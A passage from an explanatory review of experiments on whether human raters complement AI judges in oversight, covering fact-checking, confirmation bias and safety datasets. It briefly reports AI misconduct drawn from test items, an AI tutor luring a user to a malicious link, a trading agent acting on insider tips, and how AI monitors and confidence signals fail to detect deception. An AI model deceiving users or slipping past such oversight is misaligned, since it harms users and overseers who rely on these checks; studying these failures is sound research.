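The evidence did not make people much better at catching the AI's errors. About five points of the six-point gain over unaided raters came from sentences that the AI had judged correctly, so the evidence mostly stopped people from replacing correct verdicts with wrong ones. The gain is also less certain than the over-reliance, because it was the only significant improvement among nine kinds of help (p = 0.023), and overall accuracy was not significantly higher than with the fuller report.

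The two opposing reports, a simple form of debate, prevented over-reliance but did not help when the AI was right. Raters may just have ignored the reports, which contained twice as much text as any other kind of help. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

### What practice changed

Jain and colleagues' best result, 91.3%, combines routing with evidence. In a later round, 264 people rated the doubtful sentences using search results and quotations. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time, so many of their errors must have differed from person to person. Replacing 71.3% with 84.5% in the earlier calculation gives a gain of 3.5 points over the AI alone, which matches the reported total apart from rounding.

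The researchers compare this with the 89.3% from routing to unaided raters. But those raters came from the first round, when the task was new, while the later round was open to everyone who had already taken part. The two-point difference therefore combines the effects of evidence and practice.

A third wave of experiments allows a fairer comparison because it tested experienced raters with and without help. Without help, individuals got 82.7% of all sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first round. Routing the doubtful sentences to a majority vote of these raters gave 90.3%, and showing them the evidence gave 90.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full report, with verdicts and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and accuracy after routing to 88.9%.

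Routing still helped once raters had practice, but assistance no longer did. With experience, unaided individuals improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the doubtful sentences. Less experienced raters had reached about the same level, 73.3%, with evidence, the best form of assistance. Some of the improvement with experience may be selection, if the better raters were more likely to come back. Either way, a developer who tests an assistant on newcomers could end up giving it to experienced staff who would do better without it.

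### Checking an answer after seeing it

Raters who saw evidence without a verdict could approach the question with an open mind, but a judge will often know or be able to guess what the AI has concluded. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people in that position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Participants knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

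In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers had picked the questions so that the AI, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI's direct answers.

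The inequality at the start of this section explains the shortfall. In the 192 cases where the AI's initial answer was wrong, people reached the right answer 72 times, or about 38%. Their overall score implies that they spoiled about 18% of the AI's right answers. They therefore fixed wrong answers at roughly twice the rate they spoiled right ones, but they needed a ratio of three. In 20 of the 72 successes, the result owed little to their judgement because the AI argued for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the AI in a contradiction or pieced the answer together by probing it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues doubt that these methods would work against an AI that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

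Half of the participants first read an AI-written argument for each answer. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant effect on accuracy. The arguments made people less inclined to move towards the AI's answer. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read them were also right more often when the AI was wrong. However, the probabilities they gave for their final answers were less accurate. Together with the opposing reports in the DeepMind study, these results suggest that hearing both sides makes people defer less to the AI without reliably making them more accurate overall.

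One objection is that these participants had about seven minutes per question and nothing to check the AI against. The second experiment gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, spread over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. They first read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and the answer was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would steer a layperson in a useful direction, so the list was a weak form of help.

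On average, people became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, suggesting that people may have trusted the conclusion more whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it. The experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that the questions were hard and the web contained material that would also have misled an unbiased layperson. To separate the two explanations, some participants would have had to do the same research before seeing the AI's answer.

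The closest thing to that comparison is a group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 among people who had seen the AI's answer but not the list. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answer, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With ten people this is only suggestive, but seeing the answer seems to have pulled most people, both the strongest and the weakest, towards the AI's own score.

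Hybridisation, which combines human and AI ratings, depends on people making different errors from the AI, so a judge who has been influenced by the AI's answer adds less. It is safer to record the human verdict before the judge sees the AI's, and then compare the two.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. They may have succeeded largely by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This is real complementarity, but it comes from people knowing things the model didn't, and newer models have fewer of those gaps.

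## Do the gains carry over to safety tasks?

Besides checking facts, a judge overseeing an AI may have to decide whether an assistant is deceiving its user, or whether a robot should carry out an instruction. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues compared people and AI on 3,957 items from eight datasets of such decisions. The AI judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The 416 paid raters gave 35,613 judgements: three per item without help, and three more with each of two forms of AI assistance. The most common answer among the three raters counted as the human answer.

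The researchers kept only tasks that had reliable reference answers and on which a trial model scored below 70%. They most often rejected a dataset because AI had already nearly mastered it. For example, the trial model scored 95.8% on a test of spotting hidden backdoors in code. The results therefore describe tasks that are still hard for AI, where people have the most room to help.

### Measuring what people could add

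Shi and colleagues call the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong the opportunity, Ω. The reverse share is the risk, R. If H and A equal 1 when the human and AI answers are right and 0 when they are wrong, then

Ω = Pr(H = 1, A = 0) and R = Pr(H = 0, A = 1)

For Sonnet and unassisted people, the items divide as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
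| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect selector would choose the right answer whenever either source had it, so it would fail only on the 22.0% of items that both got wrong. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity Ω, 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%, or equally the human accuracy plus R, 62.5 + 15.5. Its gain over the better source is the smaller of Ω and R, which is 12.7 points. A real selector improves on the AI only if it assigns people more items from the 12.7% that only people got right than from the 15.5% that only the AI got right.

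The opportunity also depends on how often people and Sonnet were wrong on the same items. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13% of items (0.375 × 0.347), and the opportunity would have been nearly 22%. Their mistakes overlapped more than that, which made the opportunity about nine points smaller.

Even so, people's errors overlapped less with the models' errors than the models' errors did with each other. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On the items that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, people and Gemini were almost equally accurate, at 64.6% and 64.9%. But a perfect selector would score 79.1% when choosing between Sonnet and people, compared with 74.9% when choosing between Sonnet and Gemini. The two models probably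 share more errors because they learned from similar data by similar methods.

The potential gain varied widely between tasks, as these test results show.

| Dataset and task | People | Sonnet | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench: mark four statements about a culture true or false | 71.0% | 72.8% | 83.7% |
| Attune: say which of two chatbot replies a user preferred | 46.1% | 53.4% | 70.4% |
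| SafeAgentBench: decide whether a household robot should do a task | 84.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% |
| Liars' Bench: say whether an assistant's last message is deceptive | 46.9% | 46.6% | 61.5% |
| BBEH-Safety: solve reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 49.2% | 60.5% |
| FACTS: answer factual questions, often in several steps | 80.4% | 81.2% | 91.2% |
| Diff-Aware: judge questions of bias and fairness | 37.9% | 84.5% | 91.4% |
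| SHADE-Arena: say whether an AI agent acted suspiciously | 61.0% | 68.9% | 84.9% |

The perfect selector's gains include lucky guesses. On Attune, it gains 17 points from people who picked the right reply out of two less than half the time. Coin tosses would raise its accuracy even more, to 76.7%, because they would be right on half of Sonnet's errors. No real selector could identify the correct tosses in advance. Guessing also lowers the correlation between people's errors and a model's, so the figure of 0.41 may overstate how much people's knowledge adds to the models' judgments.

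Luck cannot explain all of it, though. On robot tasks with clearly specified actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. People were also more cautious in general, and refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. In a set of messages about insider trading, people cleared 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and made the opposite error twice.

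### Help that spread the AI's mistakes

One form of assistance showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short argument. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would not simply pick its top answer. In the other form, Gemini split the question into subtasks and answered each one several times. When its answers to a subtask were consistent, it filled one in for the rater to check or edit. The rater answered the remaining subtasks, and Gemini then either split the problem further or drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

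The table compares people who had each form of help with unassisted people on the same items. Some of its figures are calculated from the published ones.

| | Sonnet, no help | Sonnet, candidate answers | Gemini, no help | Gemini, subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Human accuracy, model right | 76.3% | 83.6% | 77.6% | 89.1% |
| Human accuracy, model wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
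| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Perfect selector | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

The overall averages changed little, but people lost about two-fifths of their ability to correct the model. Subtasks raised average human accuracy by two points but lowered the perfect selector's score by about five, because raters agreed with Gemini more often, whether it was right or wrong. On unsafe robot plans, human accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

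In one item, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips. It told its manager about the tips but denied acting on them directly. The reference answer is that its message to the manager was not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters got this right. The candidate answers included an argument that the agent was obscuring the real basis for the trade. All three raters who saw this argument called the message deceptive, although they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

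Shuffling the candidates gave little protection. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liars' Bench and 16% on Attune. The favourite may have still been recognisable because its written argument was more persuasive. Subtasks had a different problem, at least on CulturalBench, where Gemini filled in 96% of them and left the rater none to answer in 86.5% of sessions. The raters were mostly reviewing Gemini's work, so this was a poor test of whether people help when they focus on the parts the AI finds hard.

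These comparisons are observational, since Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned raters at random. On the robot tasks, only 11 people gave all the unassisted ratings, about 175 each, while 43 people gave the ratings with subtasks, about 45 each. The unassisted group may have been better at the task or just had more practice. But accuracy on the model's errors also fell, by 11 to 13 points for individual raters, when the researchers gave the eight datasets equal weight, so one unusual group is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

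The assistants also had no web search, although the models did when they answered FACTS and CulturalBench questions alone. Candidate answers lowered accuracy on FACTS by 26.3 points. FACTS makes up 300 of the 3,957 items, but this drop lowered the overall average by two points, more than the net decline of 0.8. Assistants with search might have reduced accuracy less on FACTS. Search would have helped less on the robot tasks, which require judging a plan.

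Shi and colleagues adapted both forms of help from an earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, which had a milder result. GPT-5-mini, which could search the web, offered two candidate answers on items where its confidence was low. Individual accuracy on these items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The candidate answers therefore did little to help people correct the AI, but they did not make people worse at it, perhaps because the assistant could search or because the test left out the model's confident errors.

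In Xu and colleagues' tests of deception, people using subtasks got none of 17 low-confidence items right. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to make the user click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about gardening as subtasks, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues therefore had the model write out the overall goal and how each subtask served it. With this change, people using subtasks were right on 71.7% of the SHADE-Arena test items, compared with 61.0% for unassisted people.

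Neither study tested the help that worked best in fact-checking, where Jain and colleagues showed raters search results and quotations but no verdict. The new results therefore do not refute that finding. They support the related finding that people tend to adopt an AI's mistakes when they see its conclusions, but the confirmation is not fully independent because Rishub Jain led all three projects.

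### Confidence did not reveal the errors

Shi and colleagues also tested hybridisation in 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a method of rescaling it, and a pairing of a model with assisted or unassisted people. They chose between the AI and people by one of three rules: take the more confident source, use people when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, or predict from both confidences which source was right. Even with the best rule for each configuration, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. The researchers picked the best rule using the test results, so a developer who had to choose beforehand would probably do worse.

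Beating the better single source is a demanding standard, because a developer may not know which source is better on a new task. On the robot tasks, choosing between Sonnet and unassisted people gave 79.3% accuracy, which was higher than Sonnet's 78.3% but well below the 84.7% from people alone. Across all test items, the best rule for this pairing improved on Sonnet by 0.9 points, out of about 12 available. The gain was largest on FACTS, which is the task most like Jain and colleagues' fact-checking. Accuracy on FACTS rose from 81.2% to 86.2%, but Gemini alone scored 89.2%, so switching models would have helped more than adding people.

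One reason for the poor results is that an AI's stated confidence can be well calibrated, meaning that it matches average accuracy, and still fail to pick out errors. Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 answers right and reports 70% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to find the 30 wrong answers. Another AI might report 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one. A threshold between the two numbers would find every error, even though this AI is badly calibrated. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) argues that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing which answers to trust.

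Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, in which cutting the error rate among accepted answers from 25% to 5% meant rejecting 52% of the right answers. In a hybrid system, those right answers would go to people, who would get some of them wrong. Rescaling the confidence rarely helps, because it usually keeps the answers in the same order.

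Discrimination was worst on deception tasks, where safety depends on it most. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence on three deception datasets, and all had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. Across their full set of tasks, the opportunity was only 8.9%, and the 0.4-point gain from routing was too small for their study to detect reliably.

Shi and colleagues similarly found that measuring confidence by the agreement among repeated answers fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. On unsafe robot tasks, 39 correct human refusals went unused because Sonnet's answers were unanimous. On the robot, Liars' Bench and SHADE-Arena tasks, about 59% of the useful human corrections were caught by neither this method nor a language model that chose the judge by reading the question, compared with only 3–4% on the other five datasets.

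When the AI was unsure, people did better than it on some tasks but not others. Among CulturalBench questions where Sonnet's samples disagreed and either people or the AI were right, but not both, people were right on 33 of 50. On the reasoning puzzles, they were right on only 11 of 28. The language model that chose judges by reading the question followed rules about where people do better, which the researchers had derived from Xu and colleagues' data. It averaged about a point below AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Methods that examined the internal workings of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, brought no consistent gain either. Developers may therefore have to measure, for each kind of task, where people add value.

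### Judgements without an answer key

Opportunity, risk and the perfect selector all require someone to know the right answer. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose reference answers were at least 90% accurate, which rules out many of the judgements that oversight requires. Attune shows the difficulty, because its reference answer is the reply that one user preferred, and the raters did not see the earlier conversation. People have authority over their own values, but that doesn't make them good at guessing a stranger's preferences. The raters matched the user's choice only 46% of the time, less often than Sonnet did.

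In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Their examples of fuzzy tasks include judging how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about whether the next AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. When debate or a similar method splits a hard question into smaller ones, some of those will be fuzzy too. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true in alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

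Without a right answer, H and A cannot be calculated, and an observer can see only how often people and the AI disagree. On yes-or-no questions, the disagreement rate D equals Ω + R. If every item in the first table had been a yes-or-no question, D would have been 28.2%. The perfect selector's gain could then be anywhere from zero, if the same source was right in every disagreement, to D/2, or 14.1 points, if each was right in half of them. The observer also couldn't distinguish the 49.8% of items that both got right from the 22.0% that both got wrong. Nor could the developer fit a selection rule, because that requires learning from past cases which source was right.

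A developer could treat the majority view of experts as the right answer. This would make the calculations possible, but they would measure agreement with experts, and an AI would score lower for correcting a mistake that most experts shared. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted. A panel of those physicists would have marked down any judge who doubted it.

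Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes with known answers: giving non-experts tasks that are hard for them but easy for experts to check, and using completed research whose results appeared after the AI's training data ends. Either would let researchers measure opportunity and risk on tasks closer to fuzzy judgement. But both use only questions that have been settled, and people and AI may complement each other differently on questions that still divide experts.
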